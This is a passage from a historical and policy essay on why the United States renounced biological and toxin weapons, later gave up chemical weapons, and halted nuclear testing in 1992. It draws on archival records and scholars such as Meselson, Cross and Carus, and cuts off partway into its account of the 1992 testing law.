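Meselson first saw why this mattered in 1963, as a summer consultant to the government's arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, he asked about a building some seven storeys high. His guide said the army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Interviewed at 94 for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalled thinking that a "super cheap strategic weapon" was the last thing the United States should introduce into the world. The country's interest was in keeping such weapons too expensive for anyone else to afford.

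On this view, biological weapons were a cheap way for weaker states to threaten stronger ones, so strong states would gain if nobody developed them. Susan Wright, a historian of science who edited *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, cites two others who made this argument at the time. One observer wrote in 1964 that cheap weapons of mass destruction would help dozens of relatively weak countries more than the big powers. Han Swyter, a former Pentagon official, argued in 1969 that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would reduce the advantage the United States drew from its nuclear and conventional forces. Wright (1990) thinks this reasoning may have been decisive in Nixon's decision, although she says his precise reasons remain obscure.

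The argument adds a large item to *b*, the gains from giving up a weapon. In the earlier invented example, a biological arsenal was worth 1 unit to a state with nuclear weapons. Suppose that ten weaker states might acquire biological weapons, and that each one that does so costs the nuclear power 5 units of security. If the nuclear power keeps developing the weapons, each weaker state has a 10% chance of following. If it stops, the chance falls to 4%. Its expected gain from stopping is

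10 × (0.10 − 0.04) × 5 = 3 units,

which is more than the 1 unit it gives up.

The result depends mostly on how much the nuclear power's example influences other states. If its renunciation lowers each state's chance only from 10% to 9%, the gain is 0.5 units and the nuclear power should keep the weapons. A large power can influence others by doing research that they copy, or by making a weapon seem normal. But a weaker state that badly needs a cheap deterrent may want biological weapons whatever the United States does.

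The historical evidence for such influence is mixed. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. The number of countries with active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, so the American renunciation was not followed by a quick decline. The number has since fallen, but we do not know how many states would have started programmes if the United States had continued its own.

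It is also unclear how much the equaliser argument influenced Nixon. Kissinger's summary for the president listed the main arguments against biological weapons: nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, the effects of biological weapons were uncertain, and first use could lead to escalation and most nations would consider it illegal. The summary did not include the spread of cheap weapons to weak states. Meselson says he put the argument to Kissinger in writing, and it may have reached Nixon that way, but it does not appear in the surviving minutes of the decisive meeting.

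### Did weaker states want them?

Cross and Carus raise a deeper difficulty for the equaliser argument by contending that biological weapons have had little military or strategic use, whether or not the owner has nuclear weapons. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the means to spread agents on a large scale. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War were the only large-scale use, and the few smaller attacks achieved little or nothing.

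If that is right, the nuclear arsenal explains less than American officials supposed. A weapon that even weak states found disappointing has a low total value as well as a low marginal one. Cross and Carus think this lack of usefulness explains the rarity of biological weapons better than moral revulsion does. They add that states readily sign away weapons of little use, especially when doing so gains them diplomatic standing.

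Part of Cross and Carus's evidence is open to the circularity objection. They infer that the weapons had low value largely because few states acquired them and fewer used them, but fear of retaliation or disgrace could produce the same record. A programme of fewer than 100 people may also have failed because its government invested too little. Cross and Carus do have some independent evidence of weak demand. In several countries, scientists who had only vague ideas of how an army would use the results pressed for a programme, and those running it then had to look for a military purpose.

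They also distinguish military use from covert use. Since the Second World War, most programmes have belonged to intelligence and security services and have concentrated on assassination, which takes only a small amount of poison. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents secretly against guerrillas. A government may therefore value a small secret supply but see no use for an arsenal, and it would lose nothing it values by renouncing only battlefield weapons.

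Biological weapons could become more valuable as biology advances. Fred Iklé, who directed the US arms control agency under Nixon, told the Senate that one reason for a ban was that new discoveries might otherwise tempt states to turn biology into weapons. Cross and Carus accept that science has changed perceptions of biological weapons, but they doubt that it will start an arms race, because making a usable weapon still takes money, organisation and real-world testing.

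### Public image and the chemical arsenal

Nixon had other reasons to act in 1969. As Wright recounts, thousands of scientists had petitioned President Johnson in 1967 against chemical and biological warfare. A nerve gas accident at the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah caused a public outcry, and foreign governments objected to American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In the summer of 1969 a Senate committee voted to cut all $16 million for offensive chemical and biological research from the defence bill.

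At the November meeting Nixon called public relations "very important" and asked for a positive statement that would show leadership while keeping national security in mind. Laird complained that the working group's report had no plan for dealing with Congress or the public. The day before, he had told Kissinger that people could support biological research but not biological warfare.

Laird was mainly worried about chemical weapons. He told the council that the United States was close to losing its chemical capability, which he considered necessary for deterrence, and that people who opposed biological warfare also opposed chemical warfare. He wanted to separate the two in the public mind. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put Nixon's decision into effect, began with an instruction to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological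 warfare".

On this account, Nixon gave up biological weapons partly to protect the more valuable chemical ones. This explanation depends on the claim that biological weapons had low military value, since the trade made sense only if the Pentagon could spare them. Wright similarly sees the decision as a compromise that gave critics part of what they wanted by renouncing the weapons of least military use. If the aim was to protect the chemical arsenal, the plan worked poorly. Mauroni notes that Congress and others continued to treat the two kinds of weapon together, which held back the modernisation of chemical arms.

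Public pressure helps explain why Nixon acted in 1969, after years of official neglect, but military value better explains which weapons he gave up. Much of the public anger was about chemicals, including the nerve gas accident and the spraying in Vietnam. If he had simply been responding to the loudest criticism, we would expect him to have given up more on the chemical side. Instead, he kept a stock of lethal chemical weapons for retaliation and reserved the right to use tear gas and herbicides.

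International pressure differed between biological and chemical weapons, however. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, so renouncing them offered a diplomatic benefit with no close equivalent for chemical weapons. Elliot Richardson, the Under Secretary of State, told the council that there was no significant international pressure to scrap chemical stockpiles. Renouncing biological weapons therefore meant a smaller military loss and a more readily available diplomatic gain, and we cannot fully separate the effects of the two in this case.

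### Toxins as a harder test

Nixon's announcement left the status of toxin weapons in doubt. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum toxin, which comes from a bacterium. Like chemical weapons, they do not reproduce or spread from person to person. But in 1970 the only practical way to make those of military interest was to grow the organisms that produce them.

The decision on toxins was harder than the one on germs, because the army saw promise in toxins and had planned to mass-produce them. A given amount of toxin could cover a larger area than the same amount of other chemical agents, and a toxin from staphylococcus bacteria was the best prospect for a weapon that would disable people without killing them. Vannoy told Kissinger's committee on 29 January 1970 that toxins "may prove to be the best thing we have".

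The officials discussed three options:

| Option | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the right to make all toxins | Preserves every possible weapon, including the staphylococcus toxin | Casts doubt on the renunciation of biological weapons |
| Keep only the right to make toxins by chemical synthesis | Fits the wording of the November decision | Looks like a loophole, and leaves the country without toxin weapons for at least three to five years |
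| Give up all toxin weapons | Leaves no doubt about the earlier renunciation | Could reopen the argument over chemical weapons |

The United States had less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, which the working group called a "token military capability". Vannoy admitted that the country had no plant that could make toxins in quantity, and said that a crash programme to synthesise them was not a high enough priority to win funding. By renouncing toxins, Nixon would mainly give up the chance of having a good weapon later.

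McRae was sceptical even about that chance. An enemy could immunise its troops against botulinum toxin, raising the dose needed to harm them 100,000-fold. Gas masks protected well against toxins in general, so toxin weapons would work best in a surprise attack. Kissinger pointed out that the United States had promised not to use chemical weapons first, and that an enemy that had started a toxin war would already be wearing masks. For retaliation, McRae preferred VX, a nerve agent that also enters through the skin.

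Kissinger was unconvinced that toxins had military value, but did not want to rule out all work on them. He recommended the middle option, according to Meselson, who guesses that Kissinger wanted to avoid a fight with Laird. In February 1970 Nixon went further than Kissinger had recommended and renounced all toxin weapons, however they were made.

Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger that urged this course. Along with technical points, it had a section on the president's authority and credibility, which included a newspaper editorial's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. Kissinger told him afterwards that this section was the only part that mattered to the president. Meselson's account is second-hand and came more than fifty years later, but the January minutes support it. Frank Shakespeare, the director of the US Information Agency, had warned that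 keeping toxins would undermine the effect of Nixon's earlier statement. Kissinger feared that critics would call the renunciation of germs a grandstand play.

Toxins were worth about as much to the army in February 1970 as in October 1969. But once Nixon had publicly renounced biological weapons, keeping toxins would have damaged his credibility, so he had more to gain by giving them up. His decision to do so suggests that a government can be willing to give up a possibly useful weapon when the gains rise. It does not show how far that willingness extends, because some officials doubted that toxins would be useful and nobody had yet built an arsenal of them.

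### The convention and the Soviet programme

Nixon hoped other nations would follow. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty against chemical and biological weapons, which the United States opposed. In the spring of 1971, the Soviet Union proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. Wright thinks the American renunciation may have helped prompt this change by signalling that the United States was now willing to negotiate.

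The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, but has no system for verifying compliance. The United States destroyed its stockpile, and in 1971 the army handed the production plant at Pine Bluff to the health department for research on poisons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be civilian. Cross and Carus report that the Soviet effort employed tens of thousands of people over more than six decades and probably produced effective munitions. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

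American intelligence had told Nixon in 1969 that it knew very little about Soviet biological weapons, and it went on to underestimate them badly. The full extent of the Soviet program began to emerge only when Soviet scientists defected, starting in 1989. Cross and Carus quote a former head of the US National Intelligence Council who considered the underestimate the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

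Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later recalled that he and his colleagues had believed Nixon's renunciation was a hoax. The belief was plausible from Moscow. Two months after the announcement, Fort Detrick had cut its research by only about a third and its staff by about 15%, and nobody had decided what to do with Pine Bluff. When Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell defensive research on toxins from a full weapons programme, Vannoy replied that it could not without fairly full inspection, which Nixon had not offered.

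### Two nuclear powers, two valuations

By 1969 the Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal. If such an arsenal were enough to make biological weapons dispensable, Soviet leaders should have found theirs dispensable too.

Cross and Carus attribute the large Soviet military programmes mainly to internal politics, bureaucratic interests and fear of rivals. A programme with tens of thousands of employees has many people with a reason to keep it going, even if it adds little to national security. Another possible explanation is that Soviet leaders saw a military use for the weapons that the Americans did not. American intelligence believed in 1969 that Soviet doctrine reserved chemical and biological weapons for retaliation in a general nuclear war. But Cross and Carus note that later evidence of a Soviet biological doctrine is so thin that the armed forces may never have had a plan for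 using the weapons in battle.

The belief in an American hoax could also have made the weapons seem more valuable. A government that thinks its rival is secretly arming may want an equivalent force, even if it would otherwise see little use for one. Nixon had expected his example to reduce other states' interest in biological weapons, but it could only do that if they believed him.

The convention also let the Soviet Union take diplomatic credit for renouncing biological weapons while keeping them. A state normally has to give up a weapon to get that credit, but the convention had no inspections, so Soviet leaders only had to keep their weapons secret.

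A state that places a low value on a weapon cannot assume that its rivals will not build it. A rival may value the weapon differently, or build it for reasons that have little to do with security. The Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons, which American officials thought they could spare. In the earlier example of ten weapons, no rival exploited the renunciation of a low-value weapon, because building it cost too much. The Soviet programme weakens the case for inferring the same from the American renunciation.

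The Soviet case has limited bearing on the claim that states give up only the weapons they can spare, because a state can keep a weapon of little use without contradicting it. But the contrast shows that germ weapons did not have a fixed low value, even for nuclear powers. One government judged their value to be low after reviewing its own arsenal, while knowing very little about its rival's.

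## Chemical weapons and their unreliable use in battle

At the November 1969 meeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the loss of germ weapons but insisted on keeping gas. The United States gave up gas about twenty years later. There is good evidence that gas achieves little against well-equipped troops, but the American government did not treat it as useless. This weakens the popular explanation that modern armies had found gas useless and so lost nothing by giving it up.

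### Tonnage and weather

Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, sets out the military case against gas. Inhaling about a milligram of vapour from the nerve agent sarin will kill a person. But an army needs about a ton of sarin, or some 300 heavy artillery shells, to cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across an open square kilometre. The same effect requires about five tons of mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and damages the eyes and lungs.

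These figures assume a light wind and fairly stable air, which often occur at night and in the early morning. The amount can vary by a factor of ten or more under other common conditions. Gas also harms people only above a certain dose, so an attacker who misjudges the weather may cause no casualties, whereas even a single explosive shell endangers anyone near it.

Germany's first chemical attacks in the First World War went badly. *Chemical Warfare in World War I* (Heller, 1984) describes how German guns fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914, but the British never suspected a chemical attack. In January 1915 the Germans fired more than 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions at Bolimov, but the liquid did not vaporise in the cold, and the Russians repulsed the assault that followed.

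The Germans then tried chlorine, which they released from cylinders when the wind was right. At Ypres in April 1915 they let about 160 tons drift over French trenches and broke the line along a six-kilometre front. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, puts the dead at more than 1,000, while Weekly (1988), in *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare*, gives 5,000. Because the German command doubted the weapon, it had no large force ready to follow the gas, and within days the two armies again faced each other from fixed positions.

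### Casualties in the First World War

By 1918 all the main armies were using gas on a large scale. Most of the figures below come from Meselson, Fitzgerald and Weekly, and the American ones from the Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Gas Warfare in World War I*.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gas casualties, all armies | About 1.3 million | Fitzgerald |
| Gas deaths, all armies | About 90,000 | Fitzgerald |
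| Share of the 15 million Western Front casualties | About 3% | Meselson |
| British gas casualties in the 27 months before mustard | About 20,000 | Weekly |
| British gas casualties in the 16 months after mustard | Over 160,000 | Weekly |
| American gas cases | 70,522, or 31% of American casualties | Army Heritage Center Foundation |
| American gas deaths | 1,221 | Army Heritage Center Foundation |

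The armies used about 100,000 tons of chemical agents, or roughly 75 kilograms for each casualty and more than a ton for each death. About 7% of gas casualties died.

The high share of American casualties from gas may be overstated. Meselson cites a 1926 Army Medical Department study that attributed most of the recorded gas cases to malingering. If that is right, gas caused less than a fifth of genuine American casualties.

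Mustard was far more effective than the gases before it. It raised British gas losses from about 740 a month to about 10,000, partly because soldiers took off their masks too soon and had little protective clothing. Germany had a near monopoly on mustard from the summer of 1917 until the last weeks of the war, yet Meselson finds that this advantage had no evident effect on the course of battle. Gas mostly injured men who stayed in fixed positions. When troops left their trenches to attack, defenders stopped them with machine guns and artillery rather than gas, because masks gave good protection and mustard took hours to work.

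He also compares German ammunition purchases with British casualties in 1917 and 1918, and concludes that gas shells were about as effective as high-explosive shells at causing casualties. The review *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* rates gas more highly, as an effective weapon that played an important part in operations, but agrees that it did not restore mobile warfare as armies had hoped it would. At least while protection against mustard was poor, gas could therefore injure soldiers about as well as explosives could, but it did little to win battles.

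### Masks, suits and mobile armies

Protection has improved since then. A well-fitted mask fully protects the eyes and lungs, and a modern suit, gloves and overboots protect the skin. Nothing soldiers can wear protects them as well against blast and shell fragments. Against unprotected troops, gas can be as effective as the same weight of high explosive, or more so, and it is much more effective against those in foxholes, which shelter them from fragments but not from gas. Against troops with masks and suits, Meselson argues, explosives do far more harm. Explosives can also destroy vehicles, guns and buildings, which gas leaves intact.

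The historian Bret Devereaux adds prices to this comparison in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, an essay on his blog ACOUP. He puts a modern American mask with filters at about $270 and a suit at about $200, compared with roughly $700 for a soldier's rifle. An army that already spends heavily on tanks and aircraft can easily afford this equipment, which can make an enemy's large chemical arsenal nearly useless.

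Devereaux's other argument is about tactics and draws on the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) describes a "modern system" of fighting that armies developed to survive industrial firepower. Troops hide and use the terrain for cover. When they attack, some pin the enemy down with fire while others move around him. Junior officers need enough training and freedom to make decisions on the spot. Devereaux broadens the idea to include mechanised offensives that aim to move faster than the defender can respond.

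Gas suits a modern army poorly. Mustard can make ground dangerous for hours or days, so using it obstructs the attacker's own advance. Sarin clears quickly but has almost no effect on crews in sealed armoured vehicles. A modern army can usually beat a weaker one without gas. In the 1991 Gulf War, by Devereaux's figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers killed in action and Iraq lost more than 25,000.

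He is describing low marginal value, meaning that gas adds little for an army that already has high explosives. Some of his supporting claims are too strong. He writes that First World War artillery figures clearly favour explosives over gas, but Meselson finds the two about equally effective, shell for shell. He also says that most nerve agents have a very short shelf life, but a National Security Council staff paper from the mid-1970s reported that American chemical agents generally lasted for decades in storage, and the munitions for at least 20 years.

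Even a rich army may neglect protection against gas. The same paper judged the ability of American forces to fight amid gas "generally inadequate and marginal at best". The Pentagon expected to spend $560–720 million over eight years correcting this, and estimated that 7,600 tons of new nerve agent weapons would cost $333 million before inflation and running costs. Protecting a soldier against gas is much cheaper than protecting him against explosives, but equipping and training a whole army can still cost more than a new chemical arsenal.

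Gas can also be useful without injuring anyone because, as Scharre and Lamberth noted, it forces the enemy to wear masks and suits. In field exercises that Meselson reviews, trained units in cool or temperate weather performed almost as well in protective gear as without it. In hot weather, wearing the American suit had about the same effect as a 10-degree Fahrenheit rise in air temperature, and hard physical work became dangerous. A 1975 computer study for the Pentagon predicted that protective gear would make troops much less effective, but according to its final report, no troop tests supported the prediction.

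Even where gas would slow the enemy, delivering it takes resources an army could use elsewhere. The American military once planned to crater enemy runways with explosives and spray them with the nerve agent VX, so that repair crews would have to work in protective suits. Each mission would have risked aircraft and crews in heavily defended airspace. The defender could have made up for the delay with more workers and machines, which were cheap and plentiful on his own territory.

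### Weak armies and unprotected targets

Gas is more useful when the target has no masks and the user has few better weapons. In *Long Ignored*, Glenn Cross (2017), a longtime American intelligence analyst, disputes the view that gas is obsolete. He argues that chemical and biological agents have worked against insurgents and badly equipped armies, and that governments fighting for survival readily turn to them.

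One of his main examples is Rhodesia, whose white-minority government secretly poisoned guerrillas in the 1970s. Its soldiers struggled to find guerrillas who avoided battle, but poison could reach them in their camps. If Rhodesian sources are credible, the programme at times caused more guerrilla casualties than conventional operations. The government still lost power within a few years.

Iraq used gas extensively against Iran from 1983. Many Iranian militiamen were poorly trained and had no masks, and Meselson accepts that gas may have worked locally against them, especially by causing fear. But he finds that it had at most a minor effect on the outcome of the war. Iraq had far more tanks, artillery and aircraft, and could replace what it lost, while Iran was short of weapons and spare parts. Iran says that 60,000 of its soldiers were treated for gas injuries, according to the Carnegie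 Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018), but this doesn't show that gas changed the outcome.

In Syria's civil war, the government used gas mostly against civilians. A sarin attack on a Damascus suburb in August 2013 killed more than 1,000 people. Devereaux points out that the government had few modern air-to-ground weapons and often dropped barrels packed with explosives and scrap metal instead. Gas added more to such an arsenal than it would have to an American one. Cross quotes a senior American official's assessment that the Syrian government probably used gas in a 2017 attack to make up for a shortage of troops.

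Syria also shows how a state may behave when pressed to give up a weapon it still wants. After the United States threatened air strikes in 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over the stocks it had declared. It kept some chemical materials, and the chemical attacks continued.

Cross and Meselson disagree less than they first appear to, since both think gas works poorly against well-equipped forces and much better against people without protection. Cross adds that Rhodesia, already isolated and under sanctions, had very little to lose by using poison. In terms of the decision rule, such a government places a high value on gas (*m*) and expects to gain little from giving it up (*b*), so we cannot tell from its behaviour which mattered more.

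### What the United States gave up

The American government kept its chemical arsenal in 1969 because the Pentagon considered it essential for deterrence. The United States already had a policy of no first use for lethal chemicals, and Nixon's decision that year, recorded in a National Security Council memorandum, only extended it to incapacitating ones, although Devereaux writes that Nixon took chemical weapons "off of the table" in 1969 with a policy of no first use.

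The Pentagon wanted gas for retaliation. If the Soviet Union attacked with gas in Europe, American troops would have to fight in masks and suits, and retaliating with gas would force Soviet troops to do the same. An October 1969 summary by National Security Council staff called gas retaliation a "middle option" between conventional and nuclear war. It also gave the opposing argument that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack, and that the nuclear threat might be more credible if the United States had no gas. Officials had still not settled the matter several years later, when *Paper Prepared by the National Security Study Memorandum 192 Ad Hoc Group* stated that nuclear weapons "may or may not be as credible a deterrent". Officials were therefore less sure that nuclear weapons could substitute for gas than for germs.

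The United States stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*, which argued in the 1980s for new chemical weapons, said the government had hoped the Soviet Union would stop too. This restraint was unilateral, but the sacrifice was limited because the United States kept about 30,000 tons of chemical agents.

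The United States resumed production in 1987 with a binary sarin shell. Each shell held two canisters of less dangerous chemicals, which mixed in flight to form sarin. The army stored one canister at a separate site until it needed the shell, which made accidents and theft less dangerous. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that Congress approved $224.2 million for the shells across fiscal years 1986 to 1990. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Chemical Weapons Convention later required the United States to destroy at least 201,728 of them.

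On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 metric tons each by 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output* reported that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then withdrew a request for $140 million to make binary weapons. He also ordered changes to some attack aircraft so that they could deliver the remaining chemical weapons, evidently because his department still wanted a credible means of retaliation.

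The agreement may have ended a programme that was already failing. The company making the canisters had fallen behind schedule, and the GAO doubted that the army could obtain enough of one ingredient. A Senate aide told the Los Angeles Times that Congress would almost certainly have stopped the programme if Cheney had not. The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* recounts that Congress had ordered the destruction of the older, non-binary weapons well before the agreement. But the army was then preparing to replace many of them with binary ones, so it expected to lose little by scrapping them.

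The order of events fits the decision rule better than the idea that gas was useless. Nixon renounced germ weapons unilaterally, after the Joint Chiefs had conceded that these weapons mattered less than gas. The United States kept gas for another two decades. It then accepted limits in exchange for Soviet ones, and in 1991 Bush tied the timing of his wider promise to a treaty. However, two weapons in one country are too few to establish a general rule. The Cold War was also ending by 1990, which would have made gas easier to give up because a gas war in Europe had become less likely and Soviet cooperation more likely.

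### Rival explanations for restraint in the Second World War

By 1945 the warring states had prepared more than half a million tons of chemical weapons, yet none of them used gas on European battlefields. They may have refrained because gas had little military value, but they may instead have feared retaliation, in which case gas could still have been valuable.

Two political scientists offer further explanations. Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), attributes restraint to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. He contrasts gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, where restraint broke down. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that gas acquired a special stigma. An international declaration had banned gas shells in 1899, before armies relied on them, and gas never became an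 ordinary weapon.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Low battlefield value | Armies use gas against troops without masks and avoid it against troops who have them |
| Fear of retaliation | States use gas against enemies that cannot reply in kind and avoid it against those that can |
| Military culture | Armies neglect gas if it does not suit their preferred way of fighting, even where it would help |
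| Taboo | Leaders demand a stronger justification for gas than for other weapons that do similar harm |

Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China fit the first two explanations equally well, because the victims had neither masks nor the means to retaliate. Separating the explanations requires a case where the enemy had one but not the other. Britain came close in 1939, when it had issued more than 38 million masks to civilians but had only a small stock of mustard gas. Germany did not attack it with gas, which suggests that masks mattered, although Germany also had little gas and may not have known how little Britain had.

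Low military value does not easily explain why Germany never used its nerve agents in battle. Germany discovered tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938, and by early 1942 it had a factory that could make 3,000 tons of nerve agent a month. The Allies did not learn of these agents until April 1945. Tabun could kill through the skin as well as the lungs, so a mask alone was not enough protection. Fear of retaliation is a better explanation, since Churchill and Roosevelt had publicly threatened to answer gas with gas, and Allied bombers could reach German cities. Moral revulsion is an unlikely explanation, because the same government murdered millions of people with gas in its camps.

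Surviving British documents support several of the explanations. In 1944, after German flying bombs began to hit London, British planners advised against using gas, mainly because it would probably lead to gas warfare across Europe. Weekly quotes Churchill's reply, in which he asked for a "cold-blooded calculation" and complained of "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". He would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. Meselson quotes a planning report from the same year in which gas was judged unlikely to be more effective than high explosives.

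The planners' first answer fits the explanation that states feared retaliation, and the report on explosives fits the explanation that gas had low military value. Churchill's complaint suggests he thought his officers' attitudes were part of the problem, as Legro's explanation would predict. Price would expect Churchill's condition that gas should shorten the war by a year, since few weapons have to pass such a test. But a leader who feared gas attacks on his own cities might set the same condition.

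Weekly ranks fear of retaliation as the strongest restraint. Meselson gives more weight to the doubts of military staffs, and thinks the threat of retaliation reinforced them. Both explanations can be true in Morrow's model, because doubts about gas lower the expected gain from using it and retaliation raises the expected harm. The 1944 papers are good evidence that British planners saw little advantage in gas, but Germany had nerve agents, so it is hard to conclude that every army held back for that reason.

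### How stigma can lower a weapon's value

A weapon may be easier to ban when it has little military value, but stigma may also lower that value. Suppose voters regard gas as shameful. Legislators then refuse to pay for new weapons, and allies refuse to store them. The army is left with ageing munitions far from the front and little practice in using them. Commanders can then truthfully tell the government that gas adds little.

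In this invented example, a well-funded chemical arsenal would add 6 units of security. Stigma keeps the arsenal's funding low, so it adds only 2. If the gains from giving it up are 3, the government renounces it, but would have kept a well-funded one. A historian who measures the weapon's value just before the decision will correctly find that it was low, but may overlook that stigma had lowered it. Stigma can also raise the gains from renouncing, since a government wins more praise for giving up a weapon that people hate.

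In the mid-1970s the United States kept 440 tons of chemical agents at a single site in West Germany. The National Security Council staff doubted that these could supply four to seven divisions for even a week. About half of the whole American stockpile was in bulk containers, and the army could not have loaded it into munitions in time. No other NATO country except possibly France had chemical weapons, and public opinion made the others unlikely to acquire them. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 218 to 186 to remove $5.8 million for a binary weapons plant. The staff considered such opposition the main obstacle to a significant binary arsenal.

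Much of the military advantage of binary weapons was political. Because these weapons were safer to store and move, the staff thought the public might accept having them closer to where troops would need them. In another summary, written in 1969, staff had already complained that the existing stocks were large enough "to arouse criticism" but too small to be effective.

Four kinds of evidence could help to show how far stigma lowered the value of gas:

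- **Technical trials.** Stigma does not change how gas behaves in the wind or whether a mask works. If gas performs badly in well-funded trials, the cause is probably physical.
- **Timing.** If funding falls after public criticism but before the military loses interest, stigma probably came first. If secret military assessments turn negative before the public objects, low value did.
- **Governments less exposed to public opinion.** If they invest much more in the same weapon, stigma may be holding the others back.
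- **Similar weapons outside the ban.** If an army makes good use of chemicals that its government still permits, the ban may be hiding the value of the rest.

The technical evidence favours a physical cause. According to Meselson, chemists in several countries have screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915 and found nothing better than the nerve and blister agents. The armies of the First World War invested heavily in gas but gained no decisive advantage from it.

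The other evidence is less clear. Meselson dates the influential American army studies that found gas ineffective against protected troops to the 1960s, when public criticism was also growing. The Soviet government faced less public pressure, and in 1990 it acknowledged having about 50,000 tons of chemical weapons, twice the American figure. This suggests stigma held back American investment. But the Soviet Union had built a huge germ weapons programme of doubtful military use, so a large stockpile is weak evidence of a weapon's value.

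Nixon exempted tear gas from his promise, which makes it the nearest thing to a chemical weapon outside the ban. American forces used it widely in Vietnam, together with conventional weapons, against an enemy that lacked masks. The 1969 National Security Council summary reported that this made it easier to kill enemy soldiers with fewer American casualties, but that the benefit seemed limited to wars like Vietnam. The army therefore found a use for a permitted chemical, but only against the kind of target on which gas has usually worked.

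Gas had little value against protected troops, probably mostly because of its physical limits, but stigma also made the American stockpile less useful for retaliation. The United States could therefore spare its chemical weapons in 1990 partly because decades of public opposition had kept it from building a more useful arsenal.

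## Nuclear test explosions and the simulations that replaced them

In 1992 the United States stopped nuclear test explosions but kept its nuclear weapons. Congress halted the tests over the objections of the weapons laboratories. Most of the computer simulations and laboratory experiments that replaced the tests did not exist yet, and the government built them afterwards.

### What a test explosion is for

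A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium shell, the pit, until a chain reaction starts. The heat ignites a small amount of fusion fuel inside the pit, and neutrons from this fuel greatly increase the primary's yield, a process called boosting. X-rays from the primary then set off the second stage, the secondary. If the primary's yield is too low, the secondary may fail, so the primary's reliability causes the most concern.

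By its own count the United States carried out 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). They had four main purposes, and some are easier to serve without an explosion than others:

| Purpose | What an explosion shows | Substitute | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New designs | Whether an untried warhead works | Computer models | Nobody has seen the complete warhead explode |
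| Reliability | Whether an old or rebuilt warhead still gives its full yield | Inspection, new parts, simulation | The combined effect of many small changes |
| Safety | Whether a warhead with a new safety feature still works, and whether an accident could set it off | Models checked against past tests | A safer explosive can require a changed design |
| Weapon physics | How materials behave in a nuclear explosion | Laboratory experiments | Each experiment covers only part of the process |

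*The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the main experiments. At Los Alamos, researchers implode full-scale mock pits, using a stand-in for plutonium that cannot sustain a chain reaction, and take X-ray images as the material collapses. In Nevada, they run "subcritical" experiments, which implode real plutonium but too little of it to sustain a chain reaction. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, in California, fires 192 lasers at a tiny pellet of fusion fuel. In December 2022, it first got more energy out of a pellet than the lasers had delivered. Scientists use supercomputers to combine the results of all these experiments into a simulation of the whole explosion. They check the simulations against data from old tests, so the substitutes for testing still depend on past explosions.

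### The 1992 law

Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell sponsored the halt as an amendment to a bill funding energy and water projects. The Senate passed the amendment by 68 votes to 26 on 3 August 1992, with 17 Republicans joining 51 Democrats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. President Bush had threatened a veto, and Defense Secretary Cheney called the measure "irresponsible".

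Its supporters talked mostly about what the country would gain. Mitchell said the halt would respond to the moratoriums Russia and France had already declared and help Yeltsin against military men who wanted to rebuild the Russian arsenal. Exon thought a test ban was the key to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

The opponents' main argument was safety. The Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992) contains a statement from Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design American warheads. Livermore wrote that most warheads in the planned smaller stockpile would lack modern safety features, such as explosives that are nearly impossible to set off by accident and pits that contain their plutonium in a fire. Adding these features would require nuclear tests. Senator Bennett Johnston read out the statement and put into the record a list of 32 accidents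 with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None had caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but two had spread radioactive material widely.

The risk of accidents, usually a reason to give up a weapon, was here a reason against halting tests, because the country was going to keep the warheads and could use tests to make them safer.

The law had these main terms:

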